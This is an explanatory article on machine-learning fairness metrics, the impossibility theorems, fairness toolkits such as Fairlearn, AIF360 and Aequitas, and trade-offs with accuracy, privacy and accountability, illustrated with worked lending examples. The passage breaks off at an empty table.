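# Fairness metric toolkits in machine learning development, and the trade-offs with accuracy, privacy and accountability

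## What fairness metrics measure and what a trade-off is

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a statistical model treats different groups of people. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use models that learn from past cases to predict something about a person, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a defendant will commit another offence. Such a model can perform well on average and still make more mistakes about one group than another, or reject one group more often. Fairness metrics measure this difference, called the group gap, and a gap of zero means parity. A protected attribute defines the groups. It is a characteristic, such as sex, ethnicity or age, that anti-discrimination law covers.

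Developers mostly get these numbers from fairness toolkits, software libraries such as Fairlearn and AIF360 that take a model's decisions, the true outcomes and each person's group, and calculate the gaps between groups. Many toolkits also include mitigation methods, which change the data, the training or the decision threshold to narrow a gap. Narrowing a gap often involves a trade-off, because the model may become less accurate or the developer may have to collect more personal data. People disagree about how much of this is unavoidable.

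After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers spent the 1960s and 1970s debating how to tell a fair employment or school test from an unfair one, but the debate faded without being resolved. It resumed in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score that some US courts use for criminal defendants, was biased against black people. The company behind COMPAS replied that the score was not biased according to a different metric. Both sides had calculated correctly, and an example with small numbers is the easiest way to see how that can happen.

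### Four counts, six rates

An invented lender has 200 applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B, and a model that approves or declines each one. The example assumes we know which applicants would repay, although a real lender never finds out what the people it declined would have done. Each applicant falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the model approved them and whether they would repay. A table of these four counts is called a confusion matrix, and the rates that fairness metrics compare all come from it.

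| | How to get it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | approved, would repay | 50 | 24 |
| False positives (FP) | approved, would default | 10 | 6 |
| False negatives (FN) | declined, would repay | 10 | 16 |
| True negatives (TN) | declined, would default | 30 | 54 |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 0.60 | 0.30 |
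| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The base rate depends only on the applicants, of whom 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. Everything below it in the table depends on what the model does.

A lender could defend this model by citing the last two rows. The model is right about 80 percent of group A and 78 percent of group B, and approved borrowers repay at similar rates, 83 percent in group A and 80 percent in group B. A declined applicant from group B could object that group A gets loans at twice the rate. The base rates explain only part of that gap, because the model also turns away 16 of the 40 people in group B who would have repaid, compared with 10 of the 60 in group A. A creditworthy person therefore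 has an 83 percent chance of a loan in group A and a 60 percent chance in group B.

In the lending example, a positive prediction means approval, which applicants want, but for COMPAS it means "high risk", which nobody wants. A false positive therefore benefits a borrower but harms a defendant.

### The metrics

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, or P(approved | A) = P(approved | B), where P stands for probability and the bar means "given membership of". The lender's approval rates differ by 0.30. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to demographic parity. The first is that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in group A and carelessly in group B, as long as the approval rates matched. This can happen unintentionally when there is little training data on group B. The second is that even a perfect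 model violates demographic parity if the base rates differ.

Their own proposal was equalised odds, which requires TPR(A) = TPR(B) and FPR(A) = FPR(B). Among people who would repay, both groups must have the same chance of a loan, and the same must hold among people who would default. Equal opportunity is the weaker version that keeps only the TPR condition, on the view that fair access for those who deserve the good outcome matters most. In the example the TPR gap is 0.23 and the FPR gap is 0.15, so the lender satisfies neither equalised odds nor equal opportunity.

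Predictive parity asks for equal precision: P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B). Here the lender comes within 0.03.

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, called the field's terminology "wildly inconsistent", and it has not become much more consistent since. Demographic parity is also called statistical parity, group fairness, equal acceptance rates and disparate impact, though not everyone treats these as synonyms. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, define predictive parity more strictly than most, also requiring that refusals be right equally often in each group. They also express every metric as a ratio of two rates, where others subtract one rate from the other. The choice matters when rates are small. If a bank approves 2 percent of one group and 1 percent of another,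 the difference of 0.01 looks negligible, while the ratio of 0.50 looks alarming.

The best-known ratio, the four-fifths ratio, comes from US employment law. It divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Under guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a result below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. The lender's ratio is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. The guidelines cover hiring and promotion, not loans, but machine learning researchers adopted the ratio and its cut-off for general use.

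Its legal standing has since become uncertain. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines reflect an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the commission's agenda projected final action on part of them in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. According to the commission's abstract, other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines as they see fit. The experts in Maurer (2026), *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, told employers not to drop their adverse-impact analysis. The ratio is therefore still worth computing,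 but a developer cannot assume that 0.80 is a legal threshold.

All of these are group metrics, which use only each person's group, the decision made about them and their outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" and prove that they can produce identical numbers for two situations that have quite different causes and that most people would judge differently. Other definitions are meant to use more information. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, given some agreed measure of similarity. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision about a person would have been the same if they had belonged to a different group and everything that group membership causes had changed to match.

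Individual and causal fairness measures are attractive but hard to apply, because someone has to supply the similarity measure or the causal model. Barr and colleagues looked for studies published between January 2023 and early March 2024 that measured a model's fairness, and found 21. Equal opportunity appeared in 11 of them, demographic parity in 10, equalised odds in 8 and predictive parity in 3. None used an individual or causal measure.

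### Twenty more loans

Suppose the lender decides that a selection ratio of 0.50 is too low and approves 20 more people in group B. Eight of them repay and twelve default. Of the 70 people the model had declined in group B, 16 would have repaid, so picking 20 at random would have found only four or five who repay.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Selection ratio, B to A | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| TPR gap | 0.23 | 0.03 |
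| FPR gap | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Precision gap | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The ratio now exceeds four-fifths. The TPR gap almost closes, because the model approves 32 of the 40 creditworthy people in group B. The FPR gap also shrinks but changes sign, so would-be defaulters have a slightly better chance of a loan in group B than in group A. The change corrects eight decisions but introduces twelve new errors, a net loss of four correct decisions in 200, so accuracy falls from 0.79 to 0.77. Precision in group B also falls, from 0.80 to 0.64, so an approved applicant in group B is now less likely to repay than one in group A.

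The precision gap is a problem for borrowers as well as the bank. Twelve more people in group B now have a default on their record, and the next model will train on those records.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure, because it treats rejecting a good borrower and making a bad loan as equally serious errors, which few people believe they are in practice. In criminal justice, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that failing to flag a future reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly flagging someone. Weighting the two lending errors differently would change the "cost" of the 20 loans and could turn it into a gain.

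### What the impossibility results rule out

Could a cleverer lender have closed all the gaps at once? Chouldechova shows why not, with an identity that follows from the definitions alone. Write *p* for a group's base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) for precision. In a group of *n* people, TP = *p* × *n* × TPR, and FP = (1 − *p*) × *n* × FPR. Among approved applicants, the number of defaulters per repayer is FP / TP, which equals (1 − PPV) / PPV. Put these together, and *n* cancels:

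FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

In the original example, the calculation is 1.5 × 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.25 for group A and 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.10 for group B, as in the table.

Suppose the lender achieves a precision of 0.80 and a TPR of 0.80 in both groups. The base rates still differ, so the first factor is 1.5 for group A and 0.67 for group B, and the false positive rates must be 0.30 for group A and 0.13 for group B. Better engineering cannot equalize these rates while precision and TPR are the same in both groups, unless the model never approves a defaulter. In that case precision is 1, the middle factor is zero, and both false positive rates are zero.

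This had happened with COMPAS. In the ProPublica data that Chouldechova used, which covered 6,150 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51 percent of the black defendants and 39 percent of the white ones reoffended within two years. The company defended COMPAS on the grounds of predictive parity, which the score came close to at every cut-off from 4 upward on its ten-point scale. But it did not balance the error rates at any cut-off. ProPublica had criticised it because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. With these base rates, the first factor in the identity is about 1.6 times as large for black defendants as for white ones. The score also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones, which pushes the false positive rates further apart.

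Many models give a probability and leave the yes or no to somebody else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the matching result for those. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.7, 70 percent really are positive, and likewise for every other score.
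- Balance for the positive class: people who truly are positive get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: the same, for people who truly are negative.

Their theorem is that all three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Calibration requires a group's average score to equal its base rate *p*. Let *x* be the average score of the positives and *y* that of the negatives, which the balance conditions make the same in both groups. The group average is then *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*, and setting this equal to *p* gives *p* × (1 − *x* + *y*) = *y*. This equation has many solutions if the groups share the same *p*, but if their base rates differ, the only solution is *y* = 0 and *x* = 1, so every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0.

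Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a panel of judges as much as to software.

People often cite these theorems as proving more than they do. The theorems show that certain fairness metrics cannot all be equal across groups at once when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. A model can still satisfy any one of these equalities, and some pairs of them. For example, the lender with precision and TPR of 0.80 in each group satisfies both predictive parity and equal opportunity, and gives up only equal false positive rates. Several gaps can also shrink at the same time, as three of them did with the 20 extra loans. The theorems concern conflicts between fairness metrics, which are different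 from the conflict between fairness and accuracy.

Whether a fairness metric conflicts with accuracy depends on the metric. Hardt and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate model always satisfies equalised odds, so those two goals are compatible. Demographic parity, however, can conflict with accuracy. A lender that made no errors would approve 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, a ratio of 0.67, and would fail the four-fifths test. The way to pass with the fewest errors would be to approve eight more people in group B, all of whom would default.

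### Three trade-offs, and when they are real

The lender has to give up two points of accuracy for fairness only if no better model is available. To check this, developers can use the Pareto frontier, which is the set of models for which no other available model is at least as good on every objective and better on one. One of the lender's models has an accuracy of 0.79 and a ratio of 0.50, and the other has an accuracy of 0.77 and a ratio of 0.83. If these are the only two models, both are on the frontier, and choosing between them is a true trade-off because each is better on one measure. If a colleague then trains a third model with an accuracy of 0.79 and a ratio of 0.85, the first two are no longer on the frontier, and the trade-off between them existed only because nobody had found the better model. The frontier depends on which models have been tried and which data were used to score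 them.

The demand that toolkits show such compromises can be traced to a software engineering review, *Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems*. In it, De Martino and Palomba (2023) reviewed 69 studies of what a machine learning system needs beyond its basic function and sorted these needs into 30 kinds. Accuracy came up in 53 of the studies, fairness in 19, privacy in 7 and accountability in 3. They list the need for metric toolkits that help developers diagnose unfairness during development as an open problem. They argue that developers should see fairness against accuracy, privacy and accountability, and should optimise for several goals at once, from the first requirements to the final checks.

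This is a sensible research agenda, but the review gives little evidence that the three trade-offs exist. It cites one study for each, and the one for privacy, a 2015 paper on privacy-preserving deep learning, is not in the review's own list of studies that deal with fairness.

The three pairs also differ in kind. Fairness against accuracy is the case worked through above, with a number on each side.

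Fairness can conflict with privacy because measuring a gap between groups requires data on who belongs to which group, and people often prefer not to share it. Training methods that hide any one person's record add noise, which may harm predictions about a small group more than predictions about a large one. This kind of privacy can also be quantified, so it is at least possible to draw a frontier between privacy and fairness.

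Accountability has no obvious metric. It means that an identifiable party must explain a model's decisions, can be challenged on them and can face consequences. De Martino and Palomba define it in one place as people and organisations bearing responsibility, and in another as a model's ability to give clear explanations, which a developer could supply without bearing any responsibility. Accountability could still conflict with fairness. Hardt and colleagues' method for reaching equalised odds sometimes decides borderline cases at random, with different odds for each group. This closes the gap in error rates between groups, but a bank using it could give only a poor explanation to an applicant rejected this way.

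People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to do with it. One camp holds that pursuing fairness, like any other goal, involves trade-offs, so developers should measure them, show the frontier to whoever is responsible and let them choose. Another replies that much of the apparent trade-off is an artefact. If the recorded outcomes are biased, accuracy measures agreement with that bias, and developers who stop at the first good model never learn whether an equally good one has a smaller gap. A third camp doubts that any metric can diagnose unfairness, because choosing which equality matters, and for whom, is a moral and political decision that a metric can inform but not make. Chouldechova, whose mathematical identity people in every camp rely on, wrote in the same paper that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

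## What the toolkits compute and which trade-offs they show

Developers in all three camps can use the same software. A toolkit takes a table of decisions, outcomes and groups, builds a confusion matrix for each group, turns the counts into rates, and compares the groups' rates as a difference or a ratio. To compare two models, the developer repeats these steps with the second model's decisions.

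### From counts to a verdict

Aequitas takes these steps as far as a pass or a fail. A team at the University of Chicago released it in 2018 as a Python library, with a web version for policymakers who don't write code. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, divide each group's rate by the same rate for a reference group, and treat the result as fair if it lies between a chosen limit and the inverse of that limit. With a limit of 0.8, as in the four-fifths ratio, anything from 0.8 to 1.25 passes. The invented lender with 200 applicants would get these results, with group A as the reference:

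| Rate | Group A | Group B | B / A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 | fail |
| False positive rate | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 | fail |
| False negative rate (share of good borrowers declined) | 0.17 | 0.40 | 2.40 | fail |
| False discovery rate (share of approved applicants who default) | 0.17 | 0.20 | 1.20 | pass |
| False omission rate (share of declined applicants who would repay) | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.91 | pass |

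With two groups, the choice of reference group doesn't affect the result, because inverting a ratio never moves it across the limits. The choice can matter when there are three groups. Suppose a model approves 50, 60 and 70 percent of the applicants in three groups. If the middle group is the reference, the ratios are 0.83 and 1.17, and both pass. If the lowest group is the reference, the highest group has a ratio of 1.40 and fails.

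Early users, both data scientists and policymakers, complained to Saleiro and colleagues that they could not choose among so many metrics. The team then made a "fairness tree", a chart that leads users from their situation to a metric. They advise giving more weight to false positives when a decision punishes people and to false negatives when it helps them. A loan helps people, so the lender should look at the two rates that count false negatives. It fails on the false negative rate but passes on the false omission rate. Advice like this shortens the list of metrics, but someone still has to choose among those that remain.

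### Large catalogues and single numbers

IBM's AI Fairness 360, or AIF360, has a much larger catalogue. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) counted more than 71 metrics and nine mitigation methods at launch in *AI Fairness 360*, and the toolkit's documentation now lists 15 methods. A few of the metrics compare base rates in the training data, so a developer can spot a difference before training a model.

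A single number can hide how each group was affected. AIF360's average odds difference is the mean of the TPR difference and the FPR difference. For the lender's original model, the two differences are −0.23 and −0.15 (group B minus group A), so the mean is −0.19. After the 20 extra loans, they are −0.03 and +0.05, so the mean is 0.01. That mean is close to the ideal value of 0 only because the two differences have opposite signs and partly cancel.

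A gap can also close because one group becomes worse off. The lender could eliminate its TPR gap by declining another 14 creditworthy people in group A. Both groups would then have a TPR of 0.60, but nobody would be better off. Researchers call this levelling down. According to the *Release Notes* for Guardian AI, Oracle's fairness library, the company changed the library's mitigation method in April 2024 to avoid such solutions. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a toolkit from the University of Oxford, recommends that data scientists focus on each group's own rates, because these show harms such as poor accuracy directly.

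Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, makes that easy. Its central tool, MetricFrame, builds a table with one row per group and one column per metric. According to Fairlearn's migration guide, MetricFrame accepts several metrics and protected attributes at once. Fairlearn's change log records that a later version added bootstrapping, which draws thousands of random samples from the test data, with replacement, and recalculates the metric on each to see how much it varies. The variation is often large. The lender's TPR gap of 0.23 is based on only 100 creditworthy people, and its standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.41.

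Fairlearn also shows the clearest evidence of active maintenance. Its *Frequently asked questions* list version 0.14.0, from June 2026, and piwheels' *fairlearn* lists another release in October 2025 and two in late 2024. The project index Ecosyste.ms, using data collected in May 2025, lists AIF360's last code change as December 2024. The AIF360 documentation it reproduces covers Python versions only up to 3.11, although 3.13 was already out. Oracle's latest listed release is from March 2025. Fairlearn is therefore the safer choice for a new project, unless the team needs one of AIF360's rarer metrics.

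### Toolkits that search for models

To see a trade-off, a developer has to compare many models, which can be produced by changing a learning method's settings, called hyperparameters. Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues (2024) found in *Aequitas Flow* that neither AIF360 nor Fairlearn had a built-in way to search through these settings. In their extension of Aequitas, which does have one, the user writes a configuration file that names the data, the methods and the range of settings to try. The software then trains the models, plots each one by fairness and performance, and marks the Pareto frontier. It handles only yes-or-no predictions, whereas AIF360 and Fairlearn can also handle predicted quantities.

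Fairkit-learn did something similar earlier by adding a search and a plot to AIF360 and scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library with no fairness metrics. In one example with the COMPAS data, it trained about 80 models and found seven on the frontier. Moving along the frontier from 68 to 63 percent accuracy raised the selection ratio from 0.45 to 0.69.

Does seeing the frontier help people choose better models? Johnson, Bartola and colleagues (2020), in *Fairkit, Fairkit, on the Wall, Who’s the Fairest of Them All?*, tested this with 54 students on a software engineering course, who did the experiment as homework. Each student used scikit-learn, AIF360 and fairkit-learn, with a different dataset for each: COMPAS, German credit records and US census incomes. Six groups used the tools in different orders. With every tool, the students had to find the most accurate model, the fairest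 model and the model with the best balance. These are the averages for the last two tasks:

| Task | Tool | Average odds gap | Selection rate gap | TPR gap | Selection ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest | scikit-learn | 0.163 | 0.213 | 0.154 | 0.570 | 0.734 |
| Fairest | AIF360 | 0.079 | 0.200 | 0.061 | 0.814 | 0.816 |
| Fairest | fairkit-learn | 0.116 | 0.225 | 0.093 | 0.725 | 0.788 |
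| Best balance | scikit-learn | 0.190 | 0.242 | 0.171 | 0.533 | 0.747 |
| Best balance | AIF360 | 0.097 | 0.258 | 0.076 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Best balance | fairkit-learn | 0.086 | 0.229 | 0.070 | 0.829 | 0.815 |

When students in Johnson and colleagues' study balanced fairness and accuracy, the models they chose with fairkit-learn were slightly less accurate than those they chose with AIF360, and fairer by about 0.01 on three of the four fairness metrics and 0.03 on the other. The AIF360 models they chose when they cared only about fairness were as accurate as the balanced fairkit-learn models, and fairer on three of the four metrics. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that fairkit-learn is better for balancing fairness and accuracy, and AIF360 for fairness alone. The headline result, that users can pick models up to 67 percent fairer and 10 percent more accurate,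 comes from a comparison with scikit-learn. Even there, the selection rate gap did not improve. It was 0.221 for scikit-learn's default models and 0.229 for the balanced fairkit-learn models.

When the students used fairkit-learn to find the fairest model, they chose models that were less fair and less accurate, on nearly every measure, than those they chose when looking for a balance. In the journal version, *Fairkit, fairkit, on the wall, who's the fairest of them all?*, Johnson, Bartola and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that users sometimes failed to pick the fairest models even with the information in front of them.

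The strongest result comes from when the students had only scikit-learn and no fairness metric. Twenty-five of them judged fairness with some kind of metric, and 21 of those used accuracy or something close to it. Eight thought high accuracy was a sign of fairness, and three thought low accuracy was. Only one of the 54 students had worked as a data scientist, so professionals might do better, but a tool that calculates the gap would at least have prevented this confusion.

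A frontier also depends on which data the toolkit used to draw it. Delaney and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, on the census data with default settings. The tree memorised its training data and made no errors there, so Fairlearn's mitigation method, which works on that data, had no TPR gap to correct. On new data, accuracy was 81 percent and the gap was 8.8 percentage points. OxonFair takes a finished model and sets a separate approval threshold for each group, using validation data that the model has not seen. With the same kind of tree, it also reached 81 percent accuracy on new data, but with a gap of 1.1 points.

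OxonFair tries every combination of thresholds, so the search time multiplies with each extra group. In a test on the census data, the search took less than a second for four groups and 43 seconds for five. This method is manageable for a few ethnic groups, but not for dozens of subgroups.

*MMM-fair* (Swati, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents the most ambitious of these tools, which combines several protected attributes and several fairness definitions in one search. A user can explore the resulting frontier, ask a language model to explain it, and export the charts for an audit. The tool works only with tables of data, and best with small or medium ones. The students struggled with a frontier of two dimensions, and it is unclear whether people choose well from one with many, because the tool's developers had planned usability studies but not yet run them.

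### Subgroups

A model can treat women and men alike on average, and black and white people alike on average, and still treat black women badly. Black women are an intersectional subgroup, which is a group defined by two or more attributes. The number of subgroups is the product of the number of categories in each attribute, so two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups. Adding disability as a yes or no makes 80, with 3,160 pairs to compare. A test set of 10,000 people would then have an average of 125 people per subgroup, and many subgroups would be much smaller.

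One solution is to have software search for the subgroups that matter, as *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) does. The program divides the data into two parts. On the first part, it tries splitting by each attribute, such as state or race, and keeps the split that gives the strongest average link between the protected attribute and the model's output. It then repeats this within each resulting subgroup. On the second part, it tests whether the links it found are real.

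They demonstrated this on a simulation of pricing at Staples, a US office supplies chain that gave online discounts to customers who lived near a rival's store. Nationwide, 6 percent of customers paid the high price, whether their income was above or below $50,000. Among white Californians, however, 8 percent of those with lower incomes paid it, compared with 4 percent of those with higher incomes. Among black men in New York, the figures were 4 percent and 1 percent.

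A search like this will also find patterns that are due to chance. FairTest found 224 subgroups in the Staples data, and at the usual 5 percent significance level, 224 tests would produce about 11 false alarms even if no real disparity existed. FairTest therefore applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. After the correction, 100 subgroups remained, and the final report listed only the 21 with a stronger disparity than the larger groups that contained them. Developers must also say in advance how many rounds of investigation they plan, and the program reserves fresh test data for each round so that they don't test an explanation on the data they drew it from.

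FairTest can also check whether some other factor accounts for a gap. In the 1973 admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley, graduate programmes admitted 32 percent of women and 48 percent of men. When FairTest compared only applicants to the same department, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant, and the one department with a clear gap favoured women. Tramèr and colleagues leave it to the user to decide, based on context and policy, whether department is an acceptable explanation.

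Two toolkits from 2026 apply intersectional analysis to medicine. Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *FairLogue*, examined a model that predicts which glaucoma patients will have surgery within six months:

| Gap | By race | By gender | By race and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| TPR | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The model identified 78 percent of the white women who had surgery but only 45 percent of the white men, with black women and black men in between. An analysis by race alone would have averaged the rates for white women and white men together.

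However, some of this increase is inevitable. The rate for a whole group is a weighted average of the rates for its subgroups, so the widest gap between subgroups can never be smaller than the gap between the groups. Small samples exaggerate the gap further. The test data contained 247 white men, and if surgery was as common among them as in the original cohort (19 percent), the 45 percent figure is based on about 46 patients and could easily be off by 14 points in either direction. To check for this, FairLogue shuffles the group labels at random many times and compares the real disparities with the shuffled ones. Here the disparities were no larger than chance would produce. Souligne and Subbian warn that this result can also occur when group membership is only weakly linked to the outcome, so it does not prove that the model is fair. They also left out subgroups with fewer than 20 people,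 which keeps the rates stable but removes the smallest minorities from the audit.

They argue that the older toolkits are largely built for one attribute at a time, which is a little unfair because FairTest searched combinations of attributes in 2015 and MetricFrame accepts several. But most of the older tools don't help users interpret results for the small groups that combining attributes creates.

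*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) puts twelve methods for narrowing subgroup gaps into one toolkit. The researchers tried them on seven kinds of model, alone and in combination. On artificial data with a known bias, the methods generally worked. For stroke prediction in 11,160 patients with an irregular heartbeat, the researchers tested the models on patients from different states and later years. Only 22.3 percent of the runs with a single method narrowed the equalised odds gap between subgroups, and on average the gap grew by 0.07. Combinations narrowed it in 26.2 percent of runs, but the average gap grew by 0.16. The best combination reduced the gap from 0.063 to 0.014 with almost no loss of accuracy, but a developer who picked one method without comparing the options would probably have widened the gap. Fairlearn offers no automated help with this choice, and notes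 that gathering better data or monitoring the system in use may do more for fairness than changing how the model trains.

### Which trade-offs become visible

Toolkits deal much better with accuracy than with privacy or accountability.

| Trade-off | What would show it | Toolkits that report it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Group gap against accuracy, for many models | Fairkit-learn, Aequitas Flow, OxonFair and mmm-fair plot it; FairSelect tabulates it | AIF360 users have to write their own search and comparison |
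| Privacy | Group gap at several levels of privacy | None | Private training has to happen in other software |
| Privacy | Success of privacy attacks, by group | None | Someone has to run the attack separately |
| Accountability | Reproducibility: whether others can get the same number | Aequitas Flow (configuration files, fixed random seeds), AIF360 (history of changes to the data) | Outsiders rarely have the data |
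| Accountability | Stability: how much the number varies between samples | Fairlearn, FairTest, FairLogue | Aequitas's pass mark takes no account of sample size |
| Accountability | Documentation that outsiders can read | Aequitas (audit reports), mmm-fair (exported charts) | No toolkit can oblige anyone to publish it or answer for it |

The first privacy row refers to differential privacy, which guarantees that one person's data can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 reduces this factor from about 2.7 to about 1.1, which gives much stronger protection but usually requires more noise. To see how this affects fairness, a developer would train the same model at several values of ε and plot the group gap for each. Any of the toolkits could calculate the gaps, but none produces this plot.

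The attacks in the second privacy row are membership inference attacks, in which someone tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a person's record was in its training data. An attack has a confusion matrix, with the attacker's guess as the decision and actual membership as the outcome. A developer who has run an attack could give those two columns and the group labels to MetricFrame and get the attack's success rate for each group. If the attacker recognised 55 percent of the training records from group A and 70 percent of those from group B, with equally many false alarms, the model would be protecting group B less well. This needs no new mathematics, so the gap in the toolkits should be fairly easy to fill.

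AIF360's history feature is useful for accountability. Each time a mitigation method changes a dataset, the toolkit creates a new copy that records the method and links to the previous version. An auditor with access to the copies could see, for instance, that somebody had altered the recorded outcomes before training.

### Models that write text

All of these metrics require a decision that turns out to be right or wrong. A language model that drafts letters to a bank's customers has no single correct output, so there are no false positives to count, and developers use other measurements.

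Counterfactual prompts are the closest equivalent to comparing two groups. The developer sends the model the same request twice, changing only a name or word that indicates a group, for example "write a reference for Maria" and "write a reference for Mark". Software then compares the two responses, perhaps by how positive they are or how similar their wording is. This method needs no true outcome or personal data. However, it measures only the effect of the changed word, and real customers from different groups may also differ in what they ask and how they write.

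Another approach is to collect many responses about each group, score them for toxicity (insults, threats and the like) and compare the share of toxic responses. Oracle added this to Guardian AI in March 2025. The result depends on the classifier that scores the responses. If the classifier tends to mark harmless sentences as toxic when they mention a particular religion, the comparison will show a gap that the language model did not cause.

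Question sets bring back right answers. The best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. A typical item describes two people from different groups and asks which of them did something that fits a stereotype. In the ambiguous version, the text does not give enough information, so the right answer is "unknown". The other version adds a sentence that settles the matter. For ambiguous questions, the bias score is

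(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1)

where the share counts only the answers that named somebody. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 ambiguous questions right and names a person in the other ten, eight times in line with the stereotype. Its score is 0.1 × (1.6 − 1) = 0.06. A model that always replied "unknown" would score a perfect zero here, but it would get every question wrong in the version with enough information. The two versions together therefore make a trade-off between bias and accuracy visible, much as a frontier does for a lender.

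OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported BBQ results in system cards, the documents that companies publish about a new model. These scores describe the model in general, so a bank can't infer from them how the model will treat customers who ask about an overdraft. LangFair, an open-source library from the US healthcare company CVS Health, instead calculates toxicity, stereotype and counterfactual metrics from responses to prompts that the developer supplies from the actual application. This is closer to what Fairlearn or Aequitas does for a lender, but the results depend heavily on whether the prompts resemble what people will ask.

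## The view that fairness has a price to be measured and chosen

Several toolkits plot gaps between groups against accuracy. People who want developers to measure trade-offs and leave the choice to whoever is responsible think the debate should focus on this plot.

In *The Ethical Algorithm*, a talk about his book of the same name, written with Aaron Roth, Kearns (2019) described a knob that sets how much unfairness a model may have. As the knob turns down, the learning method must find the most accurate model within a tighter limit. Kearns showed the resulting curves for three real datasets, including one on reoffending and one on school performance, and said that this is "where science has to stop and policy has to start".

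Much of the mathematics comes from two other teams. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, measured the trade-off for bail decisions in Florida. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out what determines the shape of the trade-off curve.

### From a price to two thresholds

Suppose a lender knows each applicant's true probability of repaying, *p*. If accuracy is the only goal, the lender should approve everyone with *p* above 1/2. Approving someone is right with probability *p* and declining them is right with probability 1 − *p*, so approving rather than declining adds 2*p* − 1 correct decisions on average.

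Now suppose the lender also cares about demographic parity, and group A has the higher selection rate. The lender tries to maximise

accuracy − λ × (selection rate of A − selection rate of B)

where λ (lambda) is the price it puts on the gap. With λ = 0.1, it will give up one percentage point of accuracy to close ten points of the gap.

Take one applicant out of *N*. Approving them changes accuracy by (2*p* − 1) / *N* on average. If they belong to group A, which has *N* × P(A) members, approval also raises that group's selection rate by 1 / (*N* × P(A)), which costs λ / (*N* × P(A)). The *N* cancels, and approval is worthwhile only if 2*p* − 1 is greater than λ / P(A), or

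*p* > 1/2 + λ / (2P(A))

For an applicant in group B, approval narrows the gap, so the cost becomes a bonus and the threshold is lower:

*p* > 1/2 − λ / (2P(B))

With groups of equal size and λ = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. The formulas hold until the gap closes. After that, a higher λ changes nothing, because moving the thresholds further would open a gap in the other direction.

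Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, proved that thresholds of this form give the highest possible accuracy for any limit on the gap. Their method trains an ordinary model to estimate the probabilities, then searches for the one number that brings the gap within the limit. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) adds methods that aim for the same optimum by changing the data or the training instead.

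Another invented lender, with two groups of equal size, illustrates the shape of the curve. Probabilities of repaying are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.8 in group B, so the base rates are 0.60 and 0.40.

| λ | Thresholds, A and B | Selection rates, A and B | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
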